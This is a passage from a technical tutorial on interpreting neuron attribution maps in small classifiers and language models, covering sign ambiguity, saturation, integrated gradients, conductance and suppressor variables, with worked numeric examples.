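In the second case, the empty centre of a handwritten 0 turns red on the map for class 0. Anyone who takes red to mean ink will mistake the centre for a stroke, so it helps to print the digit beside the map.

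### From the neuron to the class

A positive entry in a neuron's map means that the pixel raises that neuron. The second pixel of x lowers h1 by 1, and in the path maps this contributes −3 to A and +1 to B. A blue (negative) pixel in the map of h1 is therefore evidence for B.

In a deeper network, even the direction of the neuron's effect can depend on the image. In the earlier example with a second hidden layer and a class score S, each unit of h1 raises S by 8 on x. On the image (0, 0, 0.5, 0), h1 is still active, at 0.5, and h2 is 4. On this image g1 is off and g2 is on, so each unit of h1 lowers S by 5. The third pixel is red in the map of h1, with an entry of 1.5, but it lowers S by 7.5 through h1.

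### Why the sign of a tanh neuron's map is arbitrary

Changing the sign of a number changes only the sign of its tanh, so tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A tanh neuron can therefore be turned upside down without any effect on the network:

1. Reverse the sign of every incoming weight and of the bias. The pre-activation changes from z to −z.
2. The activation changes from h to −h.
3. Reverse the sign of every outgoing weight, v. The neuron now passes on (−v) × (−h) = vh, exactly as before, on every possible image.

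If h1 used tanh, the two versions would be:

| | Original | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | (2, −1, 3, 2) | (−2, 1, −3, −2) |
| Bias | −1 | 1 |
| Activation on x | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| Weight to A | 3 | −3 |
| Product map | (2, −1, 0, 1) | (−2, 1, 0, −1) |
| Path map to A | (2.52, −1.26, 0, 1.26) | (2.52, −1.26, 0, 1.26) |

Flipping a neuron's sign swaps red and blue throughout its product map. Which version a network ends up with depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Each neuron can be flipped separately, so a network with 15 tanh neurons in its hidden layer has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 versions that give identical answers.

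Two training runs may produce the same neuron with opposite signs, and averaging the two weight images would then give a blank picture. In 1988, researchers handled this by flipping signs where necessary before averaging weights over several runs.

Nearly the same flip works for a sigmoid neuron, because the sigmoid's value at −z is 1 minus its value at z. The flip shifts each logit by a constant, which the output biases can cancel. For example, h1 would contribute 3 × 0.73 = 2.19 to A before the flip and −3 × 0.27 = −0.81 after it, and adding 3 to A's output bias would make up the difference. In this case, the contribution changes sign as well as the map.

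### The same freedom in ReLU networks

Reversing all the weights of an active ReLU neuron just switches it off. But if the pixels stay within a known range, biases can make up for the reversal. For any x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) are the same function, since both return x. At x = 0.8 they work like this:

| | ReLU(x) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 1 | −1 |
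| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| Activation | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron's contribution | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Output bias | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The hidden neuron's contribution to the output is positive in one version and negative in the other. The path from the input through the neuron contributes +0.8 in both, but the neuron's bias contributes −1 in the second. The two functions differ only outside the range of pixel values (at x = 1.5 they return 1.5 and 1), so no test on real pixels could distinguish them.

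Grabska-Barwińska gives the general form of this example:

x = (1/w) × ReLU(wx + b) − b/w

The formula holds for any nonzero w, provided b is large enough to keep wx + b above zero over the whole range of inputs. Her paper prints the last term as +b/w, but it should be −b/w. With w = −1 and b = 1, the printed version gives x − 2 instead of x. Without a bias, only a positive w works, because a negative w makes the ReLU output zero for every positive x.

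She suspects that this freedom causes the sign switches in ResNet-50's maps, and her comparison of maps from before and after she removed the biases is consistent with that. In VGG-16, the correlation between the two sets of maps was above 0.95 at every layer, while in ResNet-50 it fell to about 0.3 in the first convolutional layer. But ResNet-50 also had to be retrained, and the retraining itself could have changed its maps.

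In the small network, the neuron h2 can be flipped without changing the logits. With pixels between 0 and 1, z2 stays between 1 and 6, so h2 is always on. We can replace it with a neuron that computes ReLU(6 − z2), which has incoming weights (1, 1, −2, −1) and a bias of 3. We then change the outgoing weights from 2 to −2 and give each output unit a bias of 12. On x, the new neuron has an activation of 4.5 and contributes −9 to A, whereas h2 contributed +3. The logits are still 6 and 2.

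The same replacement doesn't work for h1, which is on for some images and off for others. A ReLU neuron's lowest pre-activation over the data set is therefore worth checking. If it is above zero, the neuron's contribution could have the opposite sign in an equivalent network.

### Neurons that rule a class out

Some neurons respond to evidence against a class. Researchers pruned one MNIST network until the few remaining connections fitted in a single diagram, with each first-layer neuron drawn as a picture. An informal reading of those pictures is that the network identifies most digits by ruling out the others. Two of its neurons are roughly "not-a-0" detectors, which respond to ink in the centre, near the corners or at the extreme edges. Others act as "not-a-9" and "not-a-4" detectors. The logit for the digit 2 is always −2.39, so the network can choose 2 only when all the other logits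 fall below that value.

In the product map of a not-a-0 detector, ink in the centre of a 7 would be red because it raises the neuron's activation. A higher activation lowers the logit for 0, but only the outgoing weight shows this.

A not-a-0 detector also differs from a 0 detector with its sign reversed. An ideal not-a-0 ReLU neuron outputs zero for every 0, however well written, and larger values the less an image resembles a 0. An ideal 0 detector outputs larger values for clearer 0s and the same value for all other digits. Someone who looked only at maps for images of 0 would see no activity in the not-a-0 detector and might conclude that it had nothing to do with that digit.

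The marked pixels can also be surprising. The network's "not-a-1" detectors respond strongly to the bottom tip of a 7. A 1 has a bottom tip too, but MNIST centres each digit on its centre of mass. A 7 is top-heavy, so its lower end reaches closer to the edge than a 1 ever does. A map for one of these neurons would show ink near the bottom edge, and it would be hard to guess from the shape alone that the neuron detects "not a 1".

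### What absolute values discard

Grabska-Barwińska calls a map with signs an "attribution map" and a map with only non-negative values a "saliency map". Taking absolute values turns an attribution map into a saliency map. In the map of h1 on x, the second and fourth pixels then look alike, although they push z1 in opposite directions and blanking both would leave it unchanged. In her linear classifier, the map of the 6 for class 1 was mostly blue, but with absolute values it would look like strong support for a 1.

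Taking absolute values removes the arbitrary sign, since both versions of a tanh neuron then give the same map. But it also removes the relative signs of the pixels, which aren't arbitrary. In both versions of h1, the first two pixels have opposite signs, and only the choice of which is red is arbitrary. Multiplying the whole map by the sign of the neuron's outgoing weight to the chosen class, or to the margin, settles that choice and keeps the relative signs.

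Showing only the positive entries is riskier. Grad-CAM, a popular method for convolutional networks, does this in its maps of a class score. The same rule, applied to the product map of a tanh neuron, would show the first and fourth pixels of h1 in one version and only the second pixel in the other.

Losing the sign may be acceptable if the aim is to find which parts of an image matter. In Grabska-Barwińska's pixel-removal test, she could remove about 10% more of the image with absolute maps from the top two layers of ResNet-50 than with borrowed maps. The gain for maps based on the plain gradient was about 2%.

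### Positive and negative activations as separate roles

According to *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), the habit of describing a neuron by the inputs that push it highest comes from ReLU networks, where negative values are effectively inactive. Tanh neurons and the neurons in many current language models can be strongly active in either the positive or the negative direction.

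In these models, a neuron's outgoing weights form a fixed list of numbers, w, and the neuron adds its activation times w to a running total that later layers use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use this description to treat each neuron as a push in one direction that can be switched on or off. A negative activation pushes in the opposite direction, −w.

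Their companion piece for Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" only when its activation is negative. It does this for both the Gospel writer and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what neurons add to the output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

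Quite different text can produce a neuron's positive and negative activations. In an example from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), one neuron reaches +2.76 on computer code full of comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". A list of its highest activations would not show its negative response to phrases about time.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata counts the two directions separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

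The 90% figure supports reading each sign separately, but it doesn't show that 90% of whole neurons have one job. If every neuron did one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative, every pole would be clean even though each neuron had two jobs.

A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In one model, setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models at the same rise in error and found that some needed many more neurons. The share they had to keep ranged from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. Weak activations can therefore matter more than the first result suggests,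 particularly in smaller models.

Even two directions may be too few for gated neurons, which many language models use. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, the gate and the input, and its activation is Swish(gate) × input. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but it dips slightly below zero for negative numbers. A positive activation can therefore come from two positive sums or from two negative ones.

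Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined a neuron in OLMo-7B whose outgoing weights promote the word "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the input negative, so the neuron suppressed "again". Its activations made sense as support for "again" only when the gate and input were both negative (17.34% of cases). In those cases, "again" was often the correct next word or at least a plausible one, as after "once".

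These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's overall range was −5.12 to 3.48, so a list of the strongest activations would have missed them. They are small because Swish never falls below about −0.28. With an input of −4, a gate of 1 gives an activation of −2.92, but a gate of −1 gives only +1.08.

The labels "positive" and "negative" are still partly arbitrary here. Flipping the signs of a gated neuron's input and outgoing weights together leaves its effect unchanged, just as it does for a tanh neuron. The "John" neuron could be rewritten so that positive activations promote "John". Either way, the neuron has two directions, each with its own triggers and effect. For a tanh neuron in a small classifier, it therefore makes sense to collect the images with strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately, and to draw maps for both groups.

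### What to report with a signed map

A caption needs three facts to make the colours readable:

- **The target.** This is the quantity that red raises, such as the pre-activation of h1, the logit of A or the margin of A over B.
- **The input encoding.** This includes the values that stand for white and black, and any average or baseline that the program subtracted.
- **The outgoing sign.** This is the direction in which the neuron moves the class or margin in question. If further layers lie between, it is the sign of the slope on the image shown.

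The caption for h1 on x could read: "Product map of z1. Pixel values run from 0 (white) to 1 (black) and are not standardised. Outgoing weights are +3 to A and −1 to B, so red pixels favour A over B." The last sentence would have to change for h2. Its outgoing weights are +2 to both classes, so neither red nor blue pixels favour one class over the other.

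## Handling saturated and silent neurons

A gradient × input map can be blank even for a neuron that responded strongly to the image. This happens when the neuron is saturated, or on a flat part of its activation function. A ReLU neuron is also on a flat part whenever it is silent. In both cases the slope is at or near zero, so every entry in the map is too, regardless of how much each pixel contributed to saturating or silencing the neuron.

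### One saturated neuron, several correct answers

Suppose a tanh neuron has two inputs, each with a product of 2, and no bias. Its pre-activation is 4 and its activation is tanh(4) = 0.999. There are several ways to measure how much each input mattered:

| Measure | Result for each input | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Product map | 2 | How much the input added to z |
| Gradient × input | 0.0027 | The effect of a small change, scaled up to the whole input |
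| Removing that input alone | 0.035 | What the activation loses while the other input stays |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.50 | The input's share of the rise from 0 to 0.999 as both inputs grow together |

Removing both inputs lowers the activation by 0.999, far more than the combined 0.07 from removing each one separately. With only one input removed, z is still 2 and the activation is 0.964, so either input alone produces nearly the full activation.

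The gradient × input value is small because the slope of tanh at 4 is only 0.0013. It correctly predicts that dimming one input by 1% would lower the activation by about 0.00003. But removing that input completely would lower the activation 13 times as much as the value predicts, because the slope gets steeper as z falls.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a starker example, a network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero and removing either input alone doesn't change the output, although removing both would change it completely.

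Softmax can saturate in the same way. In the small network, class A has a probability of 98% on x, and the gradient of that probability is only 0.018 times the margin's gradient. The gradient × input map is therefore (8, −4, 0, 4) for the margin but (0.14, −0.07, 0, 0.07) for the probability. To avoid this problem, the DeepLIFT paper by Shrikumar and colleagues recommends explaining logits instead of probabilities.

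### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline to the image and averages the slopes along the way:

entry for pixel i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × (average slope with respect to pixel i along the line)

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient × input gives an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients uses the average slope on the line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the function.

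For the tanh neuron, the slope with respect to z falls from 1 to 0.0013 along the line and averages 0.25. Each input therefore gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. LRP with a very small stabiliser gives the same result here because its ratio h/z is also 0.25.

A program approximates the average with a finite number of steps:

```
total = 0
for k = 1 to m:
    point = baseline + (k/m) * (x - baseline)
    total = total + gradient of the target at point
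map = (x - baseline) * total / m
check that sum(map) is close to target(x) - target(baseline)
```

The check in the last line relies on completeness. For the tanh neuron, the entries should sum to 0.999, but this program gives 0.50 with 4 steps, 0.90 with 20 and 0.96 with 50. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding steps if the sum doesn't match that total. With a single step and an all-zero baseline, the method is gradient × input, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out.

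The equal split also depends on the straight-line path. If the first input rose to its full value before the second began rising, the first would get 0.964 and the second 0.035. Reversing the order would swap the two numbers. The total is the same for every path, so changing the path can only move credit between inputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line from the baseline to the input, which integrated gradients uses, is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Averaging over every order in which the inputs could be raised from the baseline one at a time also treats them equally, but it can give a different answer. For min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while averaging over the two orders attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the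 choice between these results somewhat subjective.

### When a silent neuron wakes up

For input x, the gradient × input map of h3's activation is zero everywhere. This is correct for small changes to x, because z3 is −0.5 and the activation doesn't change until z3 has risen by 0.5.

Blanking the fourth pixel, as in the earlier example where B wins, lowers the margin by 5.5 instead of the 4 that gradient × input predicted. The predicted 4 comes from h1, which drops from 1 to 0. The other 1.5 comes from h3, whose new activation of 0.5 adds 0.5 to A and 2 to B.

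Integrated gradients from a blank image does worse. The images along the line are faded copies of x, and z3 rises only from −1.5 to −0.5, so the neuron stays off and contributes nothing to the map. The map for the margin is (4, −2, 0, 2), which gives the fourth pixel an entry of 2 for a change that lowers the margin by 5.5. This entry is smaller than the one from gradient × input because h1 is on for only half of the line.

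Using the baseline (1, 1, 0, 0), which is x without its fourth pixel, fixes this. Only that pixel changes along the line, so completeness requires its entry to be exactly 5.5. The baseline should therefore be the alternative the researcher wants to compare with the image.

DeepLIFT has a rule, called RevealCancel, that can detect opposing inputs in a silent neuron without a special baseline. It separates the positive products from the negative ones and measures the effect of each group twice, once with the other group absent and once with it present. It then averages the two effects. For h3, with a blank image as the reference:

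- The positive products raise the activation by 0.5 if the negative one is absent and by 0 if it is present, for an average of 0.25.
- The negative product has no effect if the positive ones are absent and lowers the activation by 0.5 if they are present, for an average of −0.25.

The map is (0.125, 0.125, 0, −0.25). It sums to zero, which is the neuron's activation, but it shows that the first two pixels pushed h3 toward activating and the fourth pushed it away. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that RevealCancel may give credit to noise when a neuron's threshold exists to filter that noise out. DeepLIFT's simpler Rescale rule would give every pixel zero in that case.

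Gradient × input can also exaggerate the effect of the pixels just after a neuron switches on. Dimming every pixel of x to 49% of its value silences h1 and leaves its map blank. At 51%, its activation is only 0.02, but the map is (1.02, −0.51, 0, 0.51), with a bias term of −1. Integrated gradients from a blank image gives (0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01) at 51%, and its map grows smoothly from zero as the neuron switches on.

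### Conductance

Integrated gradients shows how the pixels affect a logit through all the neurons together. To isolate one neuron, Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced conductance, which averages the slopes of the path map along the same line:

conductance of pixel i through neuron j = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average of (slope of hⱼ with respect to xᵢ × slope of the logit with respect to hⱼ)

For h1 and class A, with a blank baseline, the conductance map is (3, −1.5, 0, 1.5). The path map is twice as large, (6, −3, 0, 3), and adding a bias share of −3 brings its sum to the neuron's contribution of 3. The conductance map sums to 3 without a separate bias share because h1 is silent on the baseline.

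Adding up the entries gives the neuron's total conductance. In a given layer, the total conductances of all the neurons sum to the change in the logit between the baseline and the image. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, show that the total can be calculated without the pixel slopes:

total conductance = sum over the steps of (slope of the logit with respect to hⱼ × change in hⱼ)

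If a neuron connects directly to the logit, the slope is its outgoing weight. The conductance of h2 to A is therefore 2 × (1.5 − 3) = −3, even though its contribution is +3. Both values are correct because h2 adds 3 to A's logit on x, which is 3 less than it adds on a blank image.

The steps matter more in deeper networks. In the earlier example with a second hidden layer and a class score S, the contribution of h1 was 8, but setting h1 to zero lowered S by only 2. As x fades in from a blank image, h1 switches on halfway along the line. It first lowers S through g2, at a rate of 5 per unit, until g2 switches off. It then has no effect until the last eleventh of the line, where g1 is on and h1 raises S at a rate of 8 per unit. These effects give h1 a conductance of −0.71 + 1.45 = 0.74. The conductance of h2 is −3.74, so the two sum to −3, which is the change in S from 5 on the blank image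 to 2 on x.

A neuron's activation can also rise and then fall along the line. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that conductance therefore needs a theory covering paths that double back.

Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that computes y = 2x and then z, printed as max(y, 1). The values they report at x = 1, where z is 1 and its slope with respect to y is 0, fit min(y, 1) instead. Since y is 2 there, max(y, 1) would give z = 2 and a slope of 1. With min, the slope multiplied by the activation is 0, but the conductance from a baseline of x = 0 is 1, because z rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.5.

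A second example, meant to show how slope times activation can overshoot, has a similar error. It uses max(y − 1, 0) with an input just below 1, where the ReLU is off and the product is zero. The overshoot occurs just above 1, where the output is tiny but the product is slightly more than 1.

In Captum, NeuronConductance uses 50 steps and an all-zero baseline by default, so it would return a blank map for h3 on x.

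### What these methods cost

Conductance and integrated gradients need a gradient at every step. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje found that, on an MNIST network, conductance with 10 steps took 564 seconds and DeepLIFT took about 15, although they note that better batching would narrow the gap.

The extra work made little difference in that test, which reset the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from their reference values and compared the change in the output with the change each method predicted. Conductance and multiplying a single slope by the neuron's change gave errors within 0.2% of each other. DeepLIFT's default rules, which include RevealCancel, gave an error 8% lower in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second.

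Shrikumar and colleagues had used the same network in the DeepLIFT paper to test which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, so they concluded that saturation and threshold problems were uncommon on MNIST. Both tests used one convolutional network, so they are weak evidence about other small classifiers, particularly those with tanh or sigmoid neurons.

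The results also depend on the baseline and on the images between it and the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that a straight line from the baseline to the input can leave the range of the training data, where training did not constrain the network's slopes. The problem is probably mild for a digit on a blank background, since a faded 3 still looks like a 3, but photographs darkened almost to black look less natural.

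Several researchers have therefore used image generators to produce curved paths through more realistic images. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested this idea on three image data sets with two types of classifier. When they replaced the curves with straight lines between the same endpoints, the maps were as good or better. The best method overall averaged straight-line maps from several random-noise baselines, without a generator, and ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. These results suggest that the choice of baseline matters more than the shape of the path.

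Even a natural-looking path can include long stretches where the output barely changes. In a single tanh neuron, these stretches add almost nothing to the attribution map because the slope for every input is close to zero. In a deep network, large positive and negative slopes can cancel, so the output stays flat while individual pixels get large attributions.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured saturation in three ImageNet classifiers. In Inception-v3, the logit reached 90% of its total rise, on average, after 28% of the path. The remaining 72% still produced a map about 2.5 times as large as the first 28% did, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. Maps from the steep part alone were less sensitive to noise and ranked pixels better in removal tests. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the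 output and the size of the gradient along the path before relying on the final map.

### A test on networks built by hand

A blank map is hard to judge as right or wrong when nobody knows how the network works. Hao (2020) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* by setting every weight of the networks by hand. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory. Sigmoid neurons called gates control what it stores, keeps and passes on.

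Hao built four such networks for three tasks:

- **Counting.** Does a string contain more a's than b's?
- **Patterns.** Does a string contain one of four pairs of letters in the right order, such as an a followed at any distance by a b? One network solved this with counters and another by tracking which state it was in.
- **Brackets.** Which closing bracket should come next?

In the counting network, each a raises a stored counter and each b lowers it by the same amount, so every letter should have a nonzero entry. Hao tested LRP on 1,000 random strings that each began with a stretch containing equal numbers of a's and b's. The table shows how often LRP left such a stretch blank as the gates became more saturated:

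| Pre-activation of the gates | Gate activation | Network accuracy | Strings with a blank stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 1.000 | 100% | 99.8% |

LRP likely fails to produce a map because it assigns relevance in proportion to the stored value, and the counter is back near zero after equal numbers of a's and b's. A flat slope is probably not the cause. Less saturated gates leave the counter slightly off zero, which is enough to produce a map but makes the network less accurate.

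A separate test varied the saturation of the neurons that update the counters in a pattern network. Gradient × input gave blank maps once these neurons' pre-activations reached about 8. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero maps at 64, but its maps at 8, 16 and 64 looked different, although the three networks computed almost the same thing.

On the bracket network, all the gradient methods, including integrated gradients, gave blank maps, while LRP marked the matching bracket. Completeness rules out a blank map if the output differs between the baseline and the string, so the integration steps probably skipped the short stretch where the output changed. The same would happen to the tanh neuron if its products were 2,000 each. With 50 steps, the program above would take its first slope at z = 80, where tanh is flat, and return two zeros instead of 0.5 and 0.5. The completeness check would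 reveal the error.

Hao also removed the highest-scoring symbols from strings until the pattern was gone. A good map should require fewer removals:

| Method | Share removed, counter network | Share removed, state network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

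Integrated gradients performed close to the best possible level on one network and little better than chance on the other, even though both networks gave the same answers. Hao deliberately made the gates extremely saturated, so the study shows how these methods can fail but doesn't measure how often they fail in trained image classifiers.

### A routine for checking a neuron

1. **Plot the pre-activations.** Draw a histogram of z over the data set and mark the value for the image being explained. For a ReLU, also mark the threshold at zero. For tanh, mark −2.2 and 2.2, beyond which the slope is below about 0.05.
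2. **Count the silent and flat cases.** Record the share of images on which the neuron is silent or beyond those marks. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron inactive only if it outputs zero on the entire training set. A neuron like h3 may be silent on one image and active on others, so a blank map for one image is no reason to ignore it.
3. **Compare the product map with the distance to the threshold.** h3 is 0.5 below its threshold, and the fourth pixel has an entry of −1, so blanking that pixel will switch the neuron on. h1 is 1 above its threshold, and the first pixel has an entry of 2, so blanking that pixel will switch it off.
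4. **Compare two methods.** Calculate gradient × input and integrated gradients for the same target, and check that the second map has the correct sum. If the maps differ by more than a bias term can explain, plot the target along the path to find where it changes.
5. **Blank some pixels and rerun the network.** Both methods miss h3 when the baseline is blank, so agreement between them is not enough. Blank the pixels in groups as well as singly, because removing one input from a saturated neuron may have almost no effect while another input keeps it saturated.

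## Checking whether a marked input carries information about the class

A product map can be arithmetically correct and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. An input can strongly affect a neuron's activation, and make the network more accurate, without carrying any information about the class.

### An input that only cancels noise

Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 1 and −1, and no bias. The first input mixes a signal, s, which differs between the classes, with noise, d. The second contains only the noise:

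- x₁ = s + d
- x₂ = d
- z = x₁ − x₂ = s

With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are 4 and 3, and their products with the weights are 4 and −3. These products add up to 1, so the neuron recovers the signal exactly. But the map marks x₂ almost as strongly as x₁, and the negative sign on x₂ looks like evidence against the class.

Suppose the signal is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the noise is 3 or −3 equally often in both. (Inputs can be negative here, as standardised pixels can.)

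| Class | Noise | Inputs | Product map | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | 1 |
| A | −3 | (−2, −3) | (−2, 3) | 1 |
| B | 3 | (2, 3) | (2, −3) | −1 |
| B | −3 | (−4, −3) | (−4, 3) | −1 |

The second input, x₂, takes the same values equally often in both classes, so it does not distinguish them on its own. The neuron still needs x₂, because the sign of z gives the right class in all four cases, while the sign of x₁ gives it in only two.

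Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, an input that carries no information about the class by itself but helps cancel noise in another input. In photographs, background areas that reveal the lighting could play this role, according to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026). *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women but whose diagnostic marker has a different normal level in each sex. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex makes better diagnoses. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the model might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

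### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described this problem for brain recordings, where one sensor might pick up brain activity mixed with the heartbeat and another only the heartbeat. They distinguished a filter, the list of weights that extract a signal from the inputs, from a pattern, which lists the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each input. In the example above, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

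A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight doesn't show which of the two it does. In another example from the same paper, the class averages differ on the first input but not on the second, yet the best linear classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first, with the same sign. The first input's correlation with the class is 0.83, the second's is 0.04, and the weighted sum's is 0.92. Ranking the inputs by weight would therefore put the uninformative one first.

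For one neuron, the formula that turns a filter into a pattern is:

pattern entry for input i = covariance of xᵢ and z / variance of z

The covariance measures how two quantities vary together. It is the average product of their distances from their own averages. In the four cases above, every average is zero, so the calculation is short:

- Covariance of x₁ and z: (4 − 2 − 2 + 4) / 4 = 1
- Covariance of x₂ and z: (3 − 3 − 3 + 3) / 4 = 0
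- Variance of z: 1

The calculation uses the weights through z. Multiplying them directly by Σ, the table of covariances between the inputs, gives the same result. Here x₁ has a variance of 10, x₂ a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9. The first entry of the product is 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 1, and the second is 9 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 0. For several neurons, Haufe and colleagues write the formula as A = ΣWS⁻¹, where the columns of W are the filters, the columns of A are the patterns, and S holds the covariances between the neurons' outputs.

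If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the filter and the pattern make the same picture. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are strongly correlated, so the two will usually differ. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* examines whether transforming the inputs to remove their correlations reduces the credit given to suppressors. However, each new input is a mixture of the old ones. In the four-case example, a standard symmetric version of this transformation gives new weights of 0.8 and −0.6. The second new input carries information about the class only because it contains some of x₁.

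### Computing the pattern of one neuron

The calculation needs the neuron's pre-activation on every image in a data set:

```
z       = pre-activation of the chosen neuron, one per image
xc      = x - average image
zc      = z - average of z
pattern = average of (xc * zc) / average of (zc * zc)
draw pattern in the shape of the image
```

For a first-layer neuron, this matches the formula exactly because z is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In later layers, or if h replaces z, the result describes only the linear part of the relationship. Adding a constant to z or to a pixel doesn't change their covariance, so the bias has no effect on the result, and the re-encoding that changed the product map of h1 would not change its pattern.

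The pattern shows which inputs contain the signal that the neuron extracts, but that signal may not be the class. For example, a neuron with weights (0, 1) on the same two inputs would extract the noise, and its pattern would be (1, 1) because the noise appears equally in both inputs.

A second calculation checks whether each input is linked to the class by replacing z with the label (1 for A, 0 for B). The covariance is then proportional to the average image of A minus the average image of B. In the example, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0) and only x₁ is linked to the class. In a finite data set, a pixel unrelated to the class will rarely have a covariance of exactly zero. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels shows how large a covariance can arise by chance.

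A pattern doesn't reliably show which inputs the neuron uses. If a third input also contained the signal but had a weight of zero, its pattern entry would be 1, even though changing that input wouldn't affect the neuron. The entries also don't add up to z, so the pattern can supplement the product map but not replace it.

### Which methods credit suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how common attribution methods behave on a problem of this kind in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Their problem has two classes and two inputs with correlated noise, one informative and one a suppressor. They applied each method to the best possible linear classifier.

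| Credits the suppressor | Gives it no credit |
|---|---|
| Gradient, and integrated gradients | Pattern, and PatternAttribution |
| LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input | FIRM, which measures how far the average output varies with an input's value |
| SHAP, which averages an input's effect over the orders in which inputs could be added | M-plots, which draw that average output as a curve |
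| Shuffling an input, or removing it, and measuring the loss of accuracy | Shapley values (the idea behind SHAP) based on explained variance, if one trained model serves for every subset of inputs |
| Partial dependence plots, which vary one input and average over the others | |
| Counterfactuals, which find the smallest change that alters the decision | |

For inputs (4, 3) in the earlier example, the nearest point on the class boundary is (3.5, 3.5), so a counterfactual changes the suppressor as much as the informative input. Wilming and colleagues print a formula for integrated gradients that wrongly contains squared inputs. For a linear model, the method gives the product map measured from the chosen baseline. Their conclusion still holds because a suppressor's entry in that map is generally nonzero.

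The methods in the right-hand column all use the correlations in the data, while a gradient uses only the model. Using the correlations isn't sufficient, though, because one version of SHAP accounts for them and still assigns importance to the suppressor.

In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues scored attribution maps for classifiers trained on artificial 8 × 8 images. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners and a strong distractor in the upper left and upper right, so any mark in the upper right was a false positive. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and trained logistic regression and a network without a hidden layer. The score was the probability that a map ranked an informative pixel above an uninformative one, so guessing would score 0.5. At the highest signal strength, the pattern-based methods and FIRM scored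 close to 1, while LIME and the shuffling methods stayed near 0.6. Some methods marked the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, more strongly than the lower left, which contained only the signal.

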